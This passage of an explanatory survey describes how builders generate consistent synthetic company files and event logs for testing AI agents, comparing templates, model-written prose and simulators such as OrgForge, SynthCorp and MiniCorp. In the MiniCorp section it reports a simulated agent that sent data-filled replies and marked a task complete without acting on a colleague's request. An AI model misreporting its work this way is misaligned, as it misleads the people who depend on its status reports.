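Licensing is one difficulty. Xie and colleagues accept only documents with a permissive licence. The WorkGenesis search prompt calls for a short note on each file's terms of use, but none of the seven checks covers permission to republish the file, which matters most if the builder wants to release the files. Booklets from a US federal agency are generally free of copyright in the United States, but a Vanguard report is a commercial publication.

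Some anchors also turn out not to be real. The Microsoft pipeline marks a file as downloadable before checking whether it is. If the download fails, a model writes a substitute. Forsythe's computer could then contain invented forecasts under Vanguard's name, and an agent that looked up the real report would find a contradiction the builder had not planned.

Another problem is that many of the anchors were probably in the models' training data, just as some models had already learned figures from the Treasury Bulletins. Xie and colleagues' results don't rule this out. On questions that depend only on the documents, a system that could search only the conversations scored 0.351 for word overlap with the right answers, while one that could search the documents scored 0.453. The first system's score may reflect memorized cases, hints in the conversations, or common words that matched by chance.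 There were only 23 such questions, too few to tell.

WINSYN has a milder version of this problem. Two of its datasets are based on real documents: a blog post from the payments company Stripe and the VS Code release notes for October 2025. Agents do not receive these documents, but a model that has memorized the release notes can predict how the project turns out. The invented employees in the VS Code emails also have microsoft.com addresses, so the dataset attributes invented discussions to a real company.

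Finally, real and invented files may look different. The Microsoft team acknowledges that the formatting of its generated files is too uniform across computers, and that the folders lack everyday clutter such as abandoned drafts. In the safety-guard task, the file names alone distinguish the two groups, since the real booklets begin with "OSHA" and the invented files with "ME042". Real engineers also keep official guidance next to their own files, so the mix is plausible in a single task. But if many tasks follow the same pattern, an agent could learn that the answer is usually in the invented files.

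### Figures still pass through the model's text

A dependency graph records only that one file uses another, whether the sources are real or invented. Harrow's plan would show that the memo draws on the workbook, but not that net sales are $101,184. If the model copies gross sales into the memo and labels them net, the deck may repeat the error even though every link in the graph is correct.

WINSYN's diaries reduce this risk because the answers and the emails both come from them. They suit its questions, which are mostly about who did what, what was decided and what remains open. But the diaries are themselves model-written text. If an entry gives Harrow's growth as 8.1%, the model still has to copy that number into each email, and no step in the pipeline would recalculate it if the discount changed.

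In Forsythe's month of simulated work, figures differed widely between files even though the agent's weekly plans listed the sources for each file it was going to create. The share of the conservative portfolio in large US companies was 14% in the workbook, 20% in the slides, 27.4% in the final PDF and 19% in a draft report. The investment committee had also voted to cut the growth portfolio's holding in emerging markets from 12% to 10%, but the final PDF and a memo to advisors showed it rising from 10% to 11.1%.

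A model-written review of the run attributes most of the agent's lost points to inconsistency between documents. This is one computer out of 1,000, and an agent wrote these files in separate daily sessions, so the planned starting files may well be better. But the problem was probably not limited to this run. The team also had a model turn the most common lessons from the simulations into advice for each occupation, and the advice for financial analysts starts with a rule that every shared figure should have exactly one authoritative source.

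Corrections also left files inconsistent. The agent changed the estimated cost of an ethical investment screen to 0.22 percentage points a year in its written recommendation, but left 0.18 in the supporting workbook and the compliance memo. A dependency graph identifies every file that needs updating when the source changes. Here the agent had corrected the recommendation, which drew on the workbook, so following the links forward from the recommendation would never lead back to the workbook.

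## Keeping all facts in one record and producing every file from it

Margaret Forsythe's files disagreed about the cost of the ethical screen because each file held its own copy of the number. A builder can avoid this by storing each fact once, outside the files, and producing every file from the stored facts. To correct a figure, the builder changes one value and regenerates the files.

Harrow's fact record could be a small database of the facts that the builder chose, such as the price, the discount and the name of the customer whose shipment was late. Code would calculate the derived facts from these. The memo could start as a template with gaps for the code to fill, such as "Net sales were [net sales], up [growth] on the second quarter." If the builder changed the discount, the next run would update the answer key and every file that gives either number. The files no longer draw on one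 another, so the program can produce them in any order.

### From five settings to a whole company

Era by Eon, the generator that Gruenbaum and colleagues built, does this for a whole company. It needs only five values:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Industry | ten, from e-commerce to manufacturing |
| Size | six tiers, from 10 to 20,000 employees |
| Business model | selling to businesses, to consumers, or to consumers through other businesses |
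| Applications | the business products that the company uses, out of 66 |
| Seed | any number |

Program code uses these to build the entity graph, Era's fact record. The graph holds every person, customer and business event in the invented company, and the links between them.

The code creates records in order of dependence, much as files are ordered in the planned file sets. It creates the employees first, each with a position, a manager, a hire date and a home country, which determines their holidays and working hours. Then it creates the customers and divides them among the sales representatives, about 20 to each. Finally, it adds the contact people at each customer, the sales deals, documents, chat messages, support tickets, recorded calls and marketing campaigns.

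This order prevents several kinds of contradiction. The code picks the sender of each support ticket from the contacts it has already created, so every ticket comes from someone at an existing customer. It assigns deals to existing members of the sales team in the same way. It also enforces rules about time, so a call about a deal cannot take place before the deal opens. Records created by employees who have since left the company still carry their names, as they would at a real firm.

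### One sales call in two systems

An agent under test works with simulators and never sees the graph. The simulators are programs that imitate business products such as Salesforce (customer records), Zendesk (support tickets) and Slack (chat). Each simulator selects the facts its product would hold and converts them to that product's format, a step Gruenbaum and colleagues call projection.

A recorded sales call, for example, exists once in the graph. The simulator for Gong, a product that records calls, shows it with its participants and full transcript. The Salesforce simulator shows the same call as a logged activity, linked to the customer, the contact and the deal. The two entries have different fields, but the participants, time and customer are the same in both.

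Each projection deliberately omits some of the record. For example, if an employee mistypes a customer's name and creates a second entry, the duplicate appears in Salesforce, where people make such errors, but not in Gong.

Each simulator rebuilds the whole graph from the five settings, or loads a saved copy, and then uses its own part of it. Dozens of separate programs can therefore describe the same company without exchanging data, as long as they all run the same version of the generator with the same seed and dates.

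The choice of applications affects only what an agent can see. If the company does not use Gong, its calls still exist in the graph, but the Gong simulator returns an empty workspace and Salesforce contains no entries that came from Gong. A tester could therefore remove one system and see whether an agent copes, while keeping the people, customers and deals the same.

However, an agent may not be able to follow every link in the graph. In their companion paper on the benchmark, Gruenbaum and colleagues describe an early question that required matching recorded calls to customer contacts. The code that computed the answer matched them by an internal identifier, but an agent could not have done so because the call system gives participants its own identifiers and the two products have only email addresses in common. The team found the problem by reading facts back through the interfaces that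 agents use, and now writes questions that join the two systems by email address.

### Keeping the output stable while the code changes

The simulators can rebuild the same company only if the generator always gives the same result. This is possible because a program's random numbers come in a fixed sequence, called a stream, that depends only on the seed. With the same code and settings, Era by Eon produces a byte-for-byte identical company on any machine.

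The difficulty starts when someone changes the code. Suppose Harrow's generator takes all its random numbers from one stream, beginning 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 6, 2. The first version of the code draws years of service for two employees, then the sizes of three orders, in tens of pumps. A later version also draws each employee's days of unused leave.

| Number drawn | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
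| 3 | Ana: 3 years of service | Ana: 3 years of service |
| 8 | Ben: 8 years of service | Ana: 8 days of leave |
| 5 | Order 1: 50 pumps | Ben: 5 years of service |
| 1 | Order 2: 10 pumps | Ben: 1 day of leave |
| 9 | Order 3: 90 pumps | Order 1: 90 pumps |
| 6 | | Order 2: 60 pumps |
| 2 | | Order 3: 20 pumps |

Adding a field for leave changed the size of every order and raised total sales from 150 pumps to 170. In a full company, it would change everything drawn after that point, including customers' names and the times of calls, so the builder could no longer tell from the output what the edit had done.

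Era by Eon prevents this in two ways. First, it divides the generator into 21 subsystems, each covering one aspect of the company, such as names, timestamps, chat or which customers have left. Each subsystem has its own stream, which starts from the company's seed combined with a number fixed for that subsystem. Harrow's orders would have a separate stream, so the new leave field could not affect them.

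Prospects, the potential customers who never bought anything, also have their own random-number stream. The generator creates about ten for every real customer, which takes more random numbers than anything else in the graph. If prospects shared a stream with other records, changing the number of prospects would alter everything generated after them.

Separate streams would not prevent the change to Ben's years of service. If the employee stream also began 3, 8, 5, Ana's leave would take the second number, and his years of service would still change from 8 to 5. For detailed values like this, Era uses a second method, which gives each value its own generator, seeded with a key that combines the value's purpose, the company's seed and the record it belongs to. For instance, the number of calls a sales representative makes comes from a key of the form "call-load/seed/rep". If Ben's years of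 service had their own key, they would stay at 8 whatever else the builder added.

Both methods isolate only the random choices. The subsystem that creates calls still reads the customer records, so changing a customer's name also changes it in every transcript that mentions it, but the calls keep their times and participants. Comparing the old and new output then shows only the records that changed and the records that refer to them. Gruenbaum and colleagues keep 83 generated companies, about 2 GB in all, and an automatic job regenerates them and reports any bytes that differ.

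Era measures every date backwards from one configured date, the company's "today", because a generator that read the current date from the computer's clock would build a different company every day. If the configured date is fixed, the generator will produce an identical company a year from now. The date can also follow the calendar, which moves the company's whole history forward by one day each day and keeps a live demonstration current.

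A fixed date is the safer choice for a test. If Harrow's history moved forward by a day, the memo of Friday 9 October would fall on a Saturday, and orders from 30 September would move into the fourth quarter and change the sales figures.

### RIKER: documents from templates

Office files also contain prose, so the generator has to turn the stored facts into sentences. Era by Eon uses templates for this, as does RIKER, a test of how well models find facts in business documents. Roig built RIKER for the software company Kamiwaza AI and describes it in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025).

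RIKER's documents are commercial leases, field reports by sales agents and staff evaluations. Roig points out that if a program generates such documents one at a time with random names, two people in the same department may have different managers, or a manager in one document may be a junior employee in another. A question such as which manager wrote the most evaluations this quarter would then have no sensible answer.

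RIKER therefore creates pools of people and companies first and records the relationships among them in a database. All three types of document draw on the same pool of sales agents, so the agent who closes a lease can also appear as the author of a field report and the subject of an evaluation. When a field report discusses a particular lease, the program makes sure the report names the right agent.

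The templates vary in tone (formal, semi-formal or casual), section order, standard passages and optional clauses. The database also records which clauses are missing, so RIKER can include a question about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause, with "N/A" as the correct answer. A database query gives the answers to questions that span many documents, such as the total monthly rent from one landlord's leases.

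RIKER can produce new documents from a new seed, so Roig tested how much scores depend on the particular documents. He ran four models on four separate sets of 368 to 420 documents, all made with the same settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored between 82.9% and 84.4%, while the much weaker Granite-4-Small ranged from 33.8% to 39.9%. A new set can therefore fairly replace an old one for testing strong models, at least with the same templates, but less so for weak ones.

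Roig kept language models out of the writing partly because of evidence that smaller models are biased towards data they generated themselves. Accuracy is another reason to avoid using them. In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) generated encyclopedias about invented people, with the facts stored in a logic programming language. They tried having Llama-3.3-70B write the articles, saw factual errors and went back to templates. The resulting text is accurate but stilted, with sentences such as "The job of David is a farmer."

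### MDBench: documents from a language model

*MDBench* (Peper, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning across several documents, all written by a language model. It started with Wikipedia tables of 5 to 17 rows. GPT-4o then edited each table so that answering a question would require several rows, and wrote the question and answer at the same time.

The prompt includes a worked example about a film's daily takings in different countries. One edit adds a second day for Germany but leaves out the country's name. It gives the takings as $195,000, which is $60,000 more than the day before. A reader has to find the earlier figure to tell that the row is about Germany.

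GPT-4o then writes one document per row. Each request is separate but contains the whole table, so the model can keep the document consistent with the other rows without reading the other documents. The documents can still conflict over details that aren't in the table, and the finished text has room for many of these because it is about nine times as long as the table. One document in the worked example calls for an interview with a fictional cinema-goer.

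Peper and colleagues filter out faulty examples with two checks. First, a model writes a justification for each answer, and a model given a second prompt scores the justification from 0 to 5. They discard any example that scores below 5. GPT-4o also answers the question three times with different background material, including the original table and the list of edits. They discard the example if any of the three answers differs from the stored one.

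About 32% of the examples survived. A human annotator then judged 87% of those valid. The published test has 1,000 examples, and a human has checked only 300 of them. If the same rate applies to the other 700, about 90 of those are faulty.

These figures do not measure how often GPT-4o misstated a fact in the prose, because the filter also removes examples with a bad edit or a wrong answer, and questions that were too hard for GPT-4o. The test scores do not isolate these misstatements either. GPT-4o answered 71.2% of questions correctly from the tables and 60.0% from the documents. Some of that gap may come from facts that the documents lost or distorted, and some from having to find the facts in much more text.

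The worked example shows why code should calculate derived facts. Its finished table gives German takings of $135,000 for the first day, but the written answer adds $133,000 to the second day's $195,000. Germany ranks first either way, but if the question had asked for the total, the answer would have been wrong.

### Tying a model's prose to the stored facts

*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also lets a model write but gives it less freedom by controlling its input. It first runs the query that answers the question on a database, then turns the tables into files. Some tables become long documents. For these, a model receives the rows in small batches, with exact field names and values. Each batch repeats the columns that identify a record, so it always shows, for example, which investment fund a figure belongs to.

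In *PowerBench* (2026), a test about electrical equipment, a program produces the tables and structured sections, so the numbers in the tables never pass through the model. The model fills only marked gaps for briefings and notes, and its instructions forbid it to invent faults, times or readings.

Names are relatively easy to check. In *SynthWorlds* (2025), the model attaches an identifier to each person, place or thing it mentions. Code then checks that every identifier is in the supplied facts and matches the name beside it. With this check, Harrow's memo could not give the wrong number for order HP-2071, but it could still name the wrong customer if that customer also appeared in the supplied facts.

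A builder can track which stored facts a text uses by having the model list them, as the pipeline for *ContinuousBench* (2026) does with every article. Its builders needed a table of about 70 known variants and typos to interpret the lists. The model also reports these facts itself, and its list shows only which facts the article mentions, not whether it states them correctly.

Finally, the builder can check the text and send it back for correction. In *Beyond Tables* (2026), one model looks for statements that the source table does not support, and another repairs them. The pipeline for *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) uses code for much of the checking, including comparing the model's extracted numbers with the source text. When a check fails, the model tries again with a list of all the errors so far, until its output passes or it runs out of attempts.

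### Templates or free prose

A document made from a template will state the stored facts correctly as long as each blank is filled from the right field. If Harrow's memo template printed gross sales under the label "net", every memo from every seed would be wrong, but correcting the template once would fix them all.

The main weakness of templates is repetition. Gruenbaum and colleagues found that one of their largest companies had 74,167 lines of call transcript made from 42 sentences. The most common sentence appeared 2,936 times, and a call could jump between unrelated subjects. They rewrote the generator so that each call takes its lines from templates on one subject. The same company then had 19,794 different lines, and the most common appeared 631 times. They accept that templates cannot match the range of style, ambiguity and error in human writing.

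When a model writes free prose, it tends to introduce errors by adding facts that aren't in the record. Suppose Harrow's record lists order HP-2071 for Fenwick Irrigation as due to ship on 12 August and shipped on 19 August. A template might produce "Order HP-2071 for Fenwick Irrigation shipped on 19 August, 7 days late." A model writing a memo might produce "Fenwick's pumps finally left on the 19th, a week late, and it cost us their September order." The memo is consistent with every stored fact, but the lost order is made up. If the workbook lists a September order from Fenwick, the two files contradict each other, and a check that only looks for the stored facts will still pass the memo.

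A model's prose can also lack variety. *PANORAMA* (2025) reports that generating articles about invented people from a profile and one fixed prompt produced repetitive texts with rigid structures. The revised method paired each profile with a real Wikipedia biography and told the model to borrow the biography's narrative structure but take facts only from the profile. This gives the model more material to draw on, but it also puts a real person's details in its input.

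Free prose also makes exact regeneration harder. A seed fixes the facts, but a model may word the memo differently each time, so the builder has to save the finished text. Gruenbaum and colleagues use a language model in only one part of their system, to design extra databases from a list of questions. They likewise save the accepted design because a second run might produce a different one.

There is little good evidence on how often current models depart from the facts they are given. Gong and colleagues give no error rate, and their model dates from 2024. Zeng's and Flynt's results suggest that a strong model usually reproduces the facts it is given, so it is probably more likely to add invented facts than to misquote the ones it has.

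PowerBench's design seems the best of these for tests that depend on exact figures. Code writes everything the answer key uses, and the model writes the sentences around it. The builder still has to check those sentences for new claims, such as a remark about a lost order, but these are easier to find in a few marked passages than in a whole memo.

### Wrong facts and missing fields

A mistake in the record reaches every file, but this is often harmless when the company is invented. If the builder types 1,420 instead of 1,240 for the number of pumps Harrow sold, the files and the answer key will all have 1,420, so they still agree.

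A wrong formula does more damage. If the code confuses gross and net sales when it calculates growth, the deck and the answer key will both give 12.6%, and an agent that works out 8.1% from the workbook will lose marks. Real-world facts are also risky, because an agent may know the correct tax rate or public holiday date.

The same problem affects statistics. Era by Eon takes patterns such as the mix of urgent and routine tickets from a table of 13 targets, three of which are estimates. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong target would produce wrong data, and that their realism score would not reveal the error because it uses the same table.

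Someone also has to design the schema, the list of what the record can hold. If Harrow's record has no field for the cause of the late shipment, a template cannot include one, and a model has to make one up. Adding a field for everything anyone might mention would take far too long. Some builders save work by borrowing a schema. MDBench takes its columns from Wikipedia and has GPT-4o edit them, and DataSpace adapts existing clinical and financial databases. But a borrowed schema covers only what its first users needed, which may not include an office's people and conversations.

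The schema also has to record when each value applies. Harrow's record has one value for the discount, 4%. If the firm had offered 5% until the end of July, an email from that month should say 5%, but a program that filled in the discount from the record would write 4%.

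## Simulating events so that facts change over time

A discount that changes partway through the quarter affects Harrow's totals as well as the emails that mention it. If the firm sold 400 of its 1,240 pumps in July at 5% off and the rest at 4% off, the discounts total $1,700 for July and $2,856 for the rest. Net sales are then $100,844, compared with $101,184 if the discount had been 4% all quarter. A July price list that nobody deleted will still show 5% in October.

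The builder could give the discount a start date and an end date. But staff also leave, managers revise policies, and IT departments move data into new tables, and each change shows up in several files. Google's *SynthCorp* argues that this history often makes business questions hard. Someone who sees only the final files has to reconstruct the history before writing a reliable answer.

### Why a snapshot of the final state is not enough

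*What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) describes an outage in a payments service that lasts from 18:42 to 20:55. At 19:05 the engineer in charge asks an agent for the status. The right answer is that someone has acknowledged the incident, its timeline has three entries, and nobody has established the cause. In a snapshot taken at the end, the same record is marked "resolved", has ten timeline entries and includes a full explanation of the cause.

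Sahu and Arora point out that a grader using this snapshot would mark the correct answer as wrong. In practice the agent would usually read the same snapshot and also answer "resolved", so the bigger problem is that the tester cannot ask the question as it arose at 19:05.

The incident record was created at 18:42 but now contains entries from after 19:05, so deleting every record created after 19:05 would leave those entries in place. Sahu and Arora's system therefore rebuilds each record as it stood at 19:05. Code removes the later entries and blanks any field that someone filled in later. A language model then works out values that have no timestamp, such as the status, and rewords descriptions that mention later events.

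The system does this in advance for every moment in the story when something happens, and saves the differences from the final state. No model runs while the agent's data is assembled, so two tests set at the same moment use identical data. The data also depends on who is asking. The product manager in the example receives only emails, and the first arrives at 21:00, so at 19:05 she can't see anything about the incident.

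Sahu and Arora say they still need a way to check whether a reconstruction of past records is accurate. A program that creates the records in date order avoids most of this problem, because it can save each record as it stood at a given time, such as 19:05.

### Recording events as they happen

To work in date order, a builder can keep the fact record as an event log, a dated list of everything that happened in the simulation. Part of Harrow's log might look like this:

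| Date | Event | Files it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Discount set at 5% | price list, email to sales staff |
| 1 August | Discount cut to 4% | new price list, email to sales staff |
| 12 August | Order HP-2071 misses its shipping date | order table, support ticket |
| 19 August | Order HP-2071 ships | order table, email to Fenwick Irrigation |

The program finds the discount on any date by reading the log up to that date and taking the last value. One event produces both the new price list and the email, so they agree on what changed and when. The July price list is now out of date, but the log records why, so the builder can ask questions about it. A model writing an email for 20 August receives only the events up to that day, which removes the main cause of documents mentioning events that haven't happened yet.

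A builder could instead finish a clean set of files and then add some outdated values. *SynthCorp* objects that this damages each table separately and leaves nothing to explain the change. For example, Harrow's workbook might have a few orders at 5%, with no email or old price list showing that 5% was once correct.

### How OrgForge runs a company day by day

OrgForge, the simulator that Flynt compared with chained and separate writing, keeps a log of this kind. It simulates a software company one day at a time and has four parts:

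- **State** is everything that can change, including open tickets, customer accounts, each engineer's stress and the health of the company's computer systems on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Planners** are language models, one per department, that read the state and the log and propose what their staff will do that day.
- **The validator** is ordinary code that accepts or rejects each proposal.
- **The event log** records each significant action, with its time, the people and files involved, and the facts. The program can add entries but never change old ones.

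The engineering department plans first, and the other departments see its plan before making their own. The validator then runs five checks in a fixed order. For example, it rejects a proposal that involves someone who does not exist, or one for a celebration when system health is below 40. It also enforces minimum gaps between events.

The planners' instructions say that the first simulated day is not the company's first day in business. Otherwise, a model might fill Day 1 with founding documents for a firm that is supposed to have years of old software.

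Generally, models propose events and write prose, while code keeps the authoritative record of the facts. Before a model writes anything, the program gives it the relevant facts, such as a ticket's number, title and status. For a daily progress meeting, the model receives a list of each person's tickets and may mention only those tickets.

Some events depend on a judgement, such as whether a colleague approves a piece of code. In that case, the model writes the review and returns its decision in a separate structured field, as either "approved" or "changes requested". The program reads only the field, so if it contains "changes requested", the engineer has to make changes even if the review is full of praise.

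This keeps the log unambiguous, but the praise stays in the file. An agent that reads the review could reasonably conclude that the colleague approved the code, which would be wrong according to an answer key based on the log. The model also decides more than the general rule suggests, because it chooses the verdict, though only from two options. The fidelity scores that Flynt reports suggest, though, that the prose usually matches the facts.

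### Clocks, departures and silence

Because people in an office work in parallel, a simulation can easily put their messages in an impossible order. Suppose Ana's simulated day has reached 10:40 when she asks Ben a question, but the program has only simulated Ben's day up to 9:15. If Ben takes five minutes to answer, his reply will be timestamped 9:20, before Ana asked the question.

OrgForge gives every employee a separate clock. When someone works alone, only that person's clock moves. When people interact, the program first moves all their clocks to the latest time among them and then adds the time the exchange takes. For example, if a colleague messages Ben at 10:40 and Ben's clock is behind, it jumps to 10:40. If the exchange takes five minutes, his reply goes out at 10:45.

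The order of events also matters when someone leaves. In Flynt's main example, a 60-day run that starts with 41 employees, four people leave and four join. When an engineer leaves, the program first hands over any open incidents while the engineer is still in the company's network of working relationships, because it uses that network to choose who takes over. It then removes the engineer and marks the systems they looked after as having no owner.

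A system whose owner has left can gain a new owner as staff document it. OrgForge records how well each system is documented, and each new wiki page adds ten percentage points. If a system was 20% documented when its owner left, five new pages bring it to 70%, and the author of the fifth becomes its owner. Older pages can still list the previous owner, so an agent has to work out who was responsible on the date in question.

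A log can also show what did not happen. When a model writes the files directly, a missing email is ambiguous, because the customer may have had no reason to write or the model may not have produced the email. In OrgForge, customers write only when a rule gives them a reason. For instance, they may complain when an outage affects software they depend on, or ask a question when their contract is within 60 days of renewal.

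If no rule applies, the customer stays silent, which Flynt calls "verified absence". For example, if an outage affects only the Redis database, a customer that uses Kafka and PostgreSQL says nothing about it, and the answer key can include that silence as a known fact. The simulator also has staff ignore about 15% of emails and logs each case, so a tester can ask which messages nobody acted on.

This depends on the prose as well as the log. If a model writing a sales update adds "spoke to them about the outage this morning", the files contain evidence of a conversation that never happened. A check for missing emails would not catch the error.

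### From an outage to a $200 credit

Flynt's worked example asks why an invoice to a customer, Acme Corp, includes a $200 credit. The answer starts with an outage on Day 8:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 8, 09:15 | A fault in the Redis database opens an incident, and system health drops from 85 to 42. |
| Day 8, 09:18 | Code finds that Acme depends on Redis and raises its support ticket to urgent. |
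| Day 8, 09:20 | Health is below 60, so code marks Acme's contract renewal as at risk. |
| Day 8, 11:42 | Acme's contact sends a complaint. |
| Day 10, 23:32 | Engineers resolve the incident after 62.3 hours. |
| After the simulation | Code calculates the credit and produces the invoice. |

Acme pays $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. Its contract gives it 2% of a month's fee for each breach day, which is any calendar day of an outage after the first. The outage touched three calendar days, so there were two breach days:

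$5,000 × 2% × 2 = $200

The amount depends on whether the agent counts calendar days. An agent that used the exact duration would find that the outage ran about 1.6 days beyond the first 24 hours and get about $160.

No single document gives the whole explanation. The invoice shows the credit, the rate and the number of breach days, but not the cause. The engineers' review covers the Redis fault but not the credit, and the complaint shows that the outage affected Acme. Every log entry for this outage has the same incident number, so code can assemble the full answer without reading any prose.

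Even in this example, Flynt dates the engineers' review to Day 9, although the outage did not end until late on Day 10. The review could be an early draft, but such reviews normally come after the repair. The log can prevent such errors only if a rule requires the review to follow the resolution.

### Turning a description into events

OrgForge's rules suit a software company, so a builder who wanted to simulate a coffee shop would have to write new ones. SynthCorp reduces this work by having a model design the events from a short description of the business. The builder also picks complications to include in the test, such as tables whose columns change or rules that appear only in a memo.

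The model first proposes event types. Routine ones, such as daily sales or a weekly stock check, fill the tables with ordinary data. Disruptions, such as a new accounting policy, change how the business works. Each event type has a description, its settings, how often it happens, which events it must come before or after, and a note on what an analyst would need to know about its effects. A person then reviews the list and can edit it in plain English. This review can catch mismatches between events, such as a setup event that creates five menu items when the daily sales event requires twelve.

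A compiler, which also uses a model, turns each event type into a short program. The program can use only twelve operations, which *SynthCorp* calls simulation primitives:

| Group | Operations |
|---|---|
| Generate (uses a language model) | design a table; write a document; define a probability distribution; produce a value; write a conversation |
| Draw at random | take samples from a distribution |
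| Work with data | add rows to a table; run a query and save the result; change a table's columns; read documents |
| Control | repeat steps; schedule a later action |

Each operation must list what it reads and what it produces, so code can check a program before running it. The compiler rejects a program that uses a table or column nobody has created. It also makes sure linked records exist. For example, a sale must take its customer number from the customer table. Recurring reports have dates in their names, so the second week's stock check does not overwrite the first.

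Another model compares each program with the event's description and looks for missing steps. If either kind of check finds a fault, the compiler tries one repair and keeps it only if it fixes the fault without causing another. Some programs still contain semantic errors, such as drawing values for two related columns independently.

### Solving the calendar

The next step is to put the events on a calendar. Let *s* be the time an event starts and *f* the time it finishes. The builder's rules about order then become inequalities:

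- "Setup comes before opening" means *f*(setup) ≤ *s*(opening).
- "Stock checks take place while the shop is trading" means *s*(trading) ≤ *s*(checks) and *f*(checks) ≤ *f*(trading).

Limits like these on the gaps between times form a simple temporal network, and a standard algorithm can check whether any calendar satisfies all of them. In SynthCorp, a model first proposes a time for every event. The solver then goes through the events in date order and calculates the earliest and latest times for each that would still allow a valid calendar. It keeps the proposed time if it falls in that range and otherwise moves it to the nearest end of the range. If the model put a stock check on Day 16 and the shop's last day was Day 14, the solver would move the check to Day 14.

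The network guarantees the order of events, but not that their timing is believable. Before execution, code checks the calendar again and rejects it if any query would read a column before the event that creates it.

Finally, the program runs the events in order, with a simulated clock that dates every row and document. A log records each operation, including its time, inputs and outputs. When an operation adds thousands of rows, the log keeps the number of rows and the rules that generated them instead of copying every row. The builders use this log, which agents under test never see, to write questions and work out the answers.

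SynthCorp's largest example covers 28 days at a coffee chain. It has 90 event types, 834 scheduled events, about 1,400 documents and 1.5 million rows. Producing it took about 2,900 model calls and 11.5 hours. Each of WINSYN's email sets took more model calls, despite being much smaller.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to WINSYN, because its emails are connected conversations, while most of SynthCorp's documents are dated copies of recurring reports. But SynthCorp saves a lot of work by designing each event type once and having code generate most of the rows.

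### The coffee shop on Day 3

A smaller example covers 14 days at one coffee shop. The shop starts recording customers' milk choices on Day 3, so an event called a menu upgrade changes several things together:

| Item | After the event |
|---|---|
| Old sales table | A frozen copy holds the sales up to the change and has no column for milk. |
| Current sales table | A new milk column is empty for every sale before Day 3. |
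| Memo | It announces the new menu and the date of the change. |
| Data catalogue | It lists both tables and the new column. |

Suppose the shop sells 100 drinks a day and 20 of them contain oat milk. An agent asked for oat milk's share of sales since the shop began recording milk should divide the 240 oat milk drinks sold from Day 3 to Day 14 by the 1,200 total drinks sold on those days, which gives 20%. If it divides by all 1,400 sales instead, it gets about 17%. The empty cells and the memo both show why the first two days should be excluded.

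On Day 10, a second event introduces free drinks for staff, which the shop records as $0 sales. To answer a question about paid oat-milk drinks, an agent must now check that the milk is oat and that the amount is above zero. The log records which event introduced each condition.

A model generating the finished database in one step must get the frozen copy, the empty cells and the memo right at the same time. It might well succeed with a handful of tables, but *SynthCorp* argues that this approach fails as the number of tables grows, because each new table adds more details that must agree.

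### Letting agents play the employees

In OrgForge and SynthCorp, the builder or a planning model decides in advance what kinds of events can happen. Another method is to give each agent an employee's role and let the agents run the company. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this with an online shop, and argues that no real company follows a script.

The shop's agents read sales data, email and chat with one another, and propose decisions to an agent acting as chief executive. They work out their own routines. Of more than 30,000 pieces of work, 58% were left over from the previous week, 31% came from colleagues' messages, and only 11% came from an agent's own plan for the week. Zeng and colleagues see this as realistic, though a large backlog could also mean the agents are bad at finishing things.

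Some events would have been hard to plan. The supply agent noticed that 19 out-of-stock products were still on sale and asked the demand agent to pause them. The demand agent sent detailed replies full of data, but marked the task as complete without ever dealing with the request. A file set containing that exchange would be useful for testing whether an agent notices that a colleague has avoided a request.

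MiniCorp also allows a builder to save the company's state and replay from it with a different decision. In one comparison, two companies began from the same state, but one had instructions to accept early losses on advertising. That company spent about $1,700 on advertising over 26 weeks and made $1,913 after that cost, while the other spent about $50 and lost $7. The result seems to rest on one run of each, so some of the difference may be due to chance. An archive like Enron's cannot provide such a comparison because it records only what the company did.

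There is some evidence that free simulation produces believable records. In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 agents played the staff of an organisation for a simulated month to create activity logs for research on detecting insider threats. Each agent planned its own day and changed the plan after talking to colleagues. Human raters found the logs more realistic than an older synthetic set and similar to records of real people. However, they judged a random sample of 100 entries from each set, so their ratings give little evidence about whether a month of entries is consistent.

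Sutradhar and colleagues compare this method to writing a novel without knowing the ending. They avoided it for WINSYN because agents might wander and leave no certain answers. They did not test it, but other results support the concern about wandering. Zeng and colleagues put the shop through ten situations, such as a supplier shipping faulty goods, and ran each one twice. The company took the right action in 11 of the 20 runs. In *CORPGEN* (2026), where simulated employees handle dozens of long tasks at once, the best completion rate was 15.2%. If a test needs Harrow to recall a faulty pump, the builder can't rely on agents acting freely to do it.

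Free simulation is also slow. In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, an agent took an average of 2,272 turns and 8.6 hours to simulate one month for one user, or about 26 turns for each file it added.

MiniCorp's agents must choose from a fixed list of actions, such as setting a price or ordering stock, and code calculates the effect on demand and profit. Approved decisions take effect the following week. Questions about prices, stock or who approved an order therefore have definite answers, so the objection about answers is only partly right. The system also records who sent each message and which data each agent looked up.

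The reasons behind a decision are much harder to establish. Nobody planned for the demand agent to ignore the 19 products, so no stored fact explains why it did. A person or another model would have to infer the reason from the messages, which is the circular problem Sutradhar and colleagues wanted to avoid. Figures in the agents' messages are also less dependable than the sales data, because each agent defines and calculates its own measures. Two agents could report different "sales" for the same week, as Harrow's deck and memo did.

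Combining the two methods may work better. A builder could plan the events that the questions depend on and let agents improvise the rest. Sutradhar and colleagues leave this for later work, and *SynthCorp* also lists agents acting as employees as future work. OrgForge already partly does this, since its planners choose much of the daily activity and its validator stops them from changing the main facts.

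### What a second run reproduces

Flynt divides OrgForge's output into three layers: main events, daily activities and wording. Runs with the same settings and seed produce the same main events, including outages, departures and which customers an outage affects. Daily activities, such as who asks whom a question, can change because models plan them. The wording changes with every run. Flynt therefore advises builders to ask only questions that can be answered from the main events.

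The first layer may be less stable than this implies. Flynt counts employees' stress and the strength of their working relationships as reproducible. But the program adjusts stress by up to five points based on the tone of model-written chat messages. Relationships also grow stronger when people work together, which depends on the planners. OrgForge uses those relationships to decide who hears about an urgent problem, so two runs with the same seed could involve different people. It is safest to save each run's log and grade agents only against that log.

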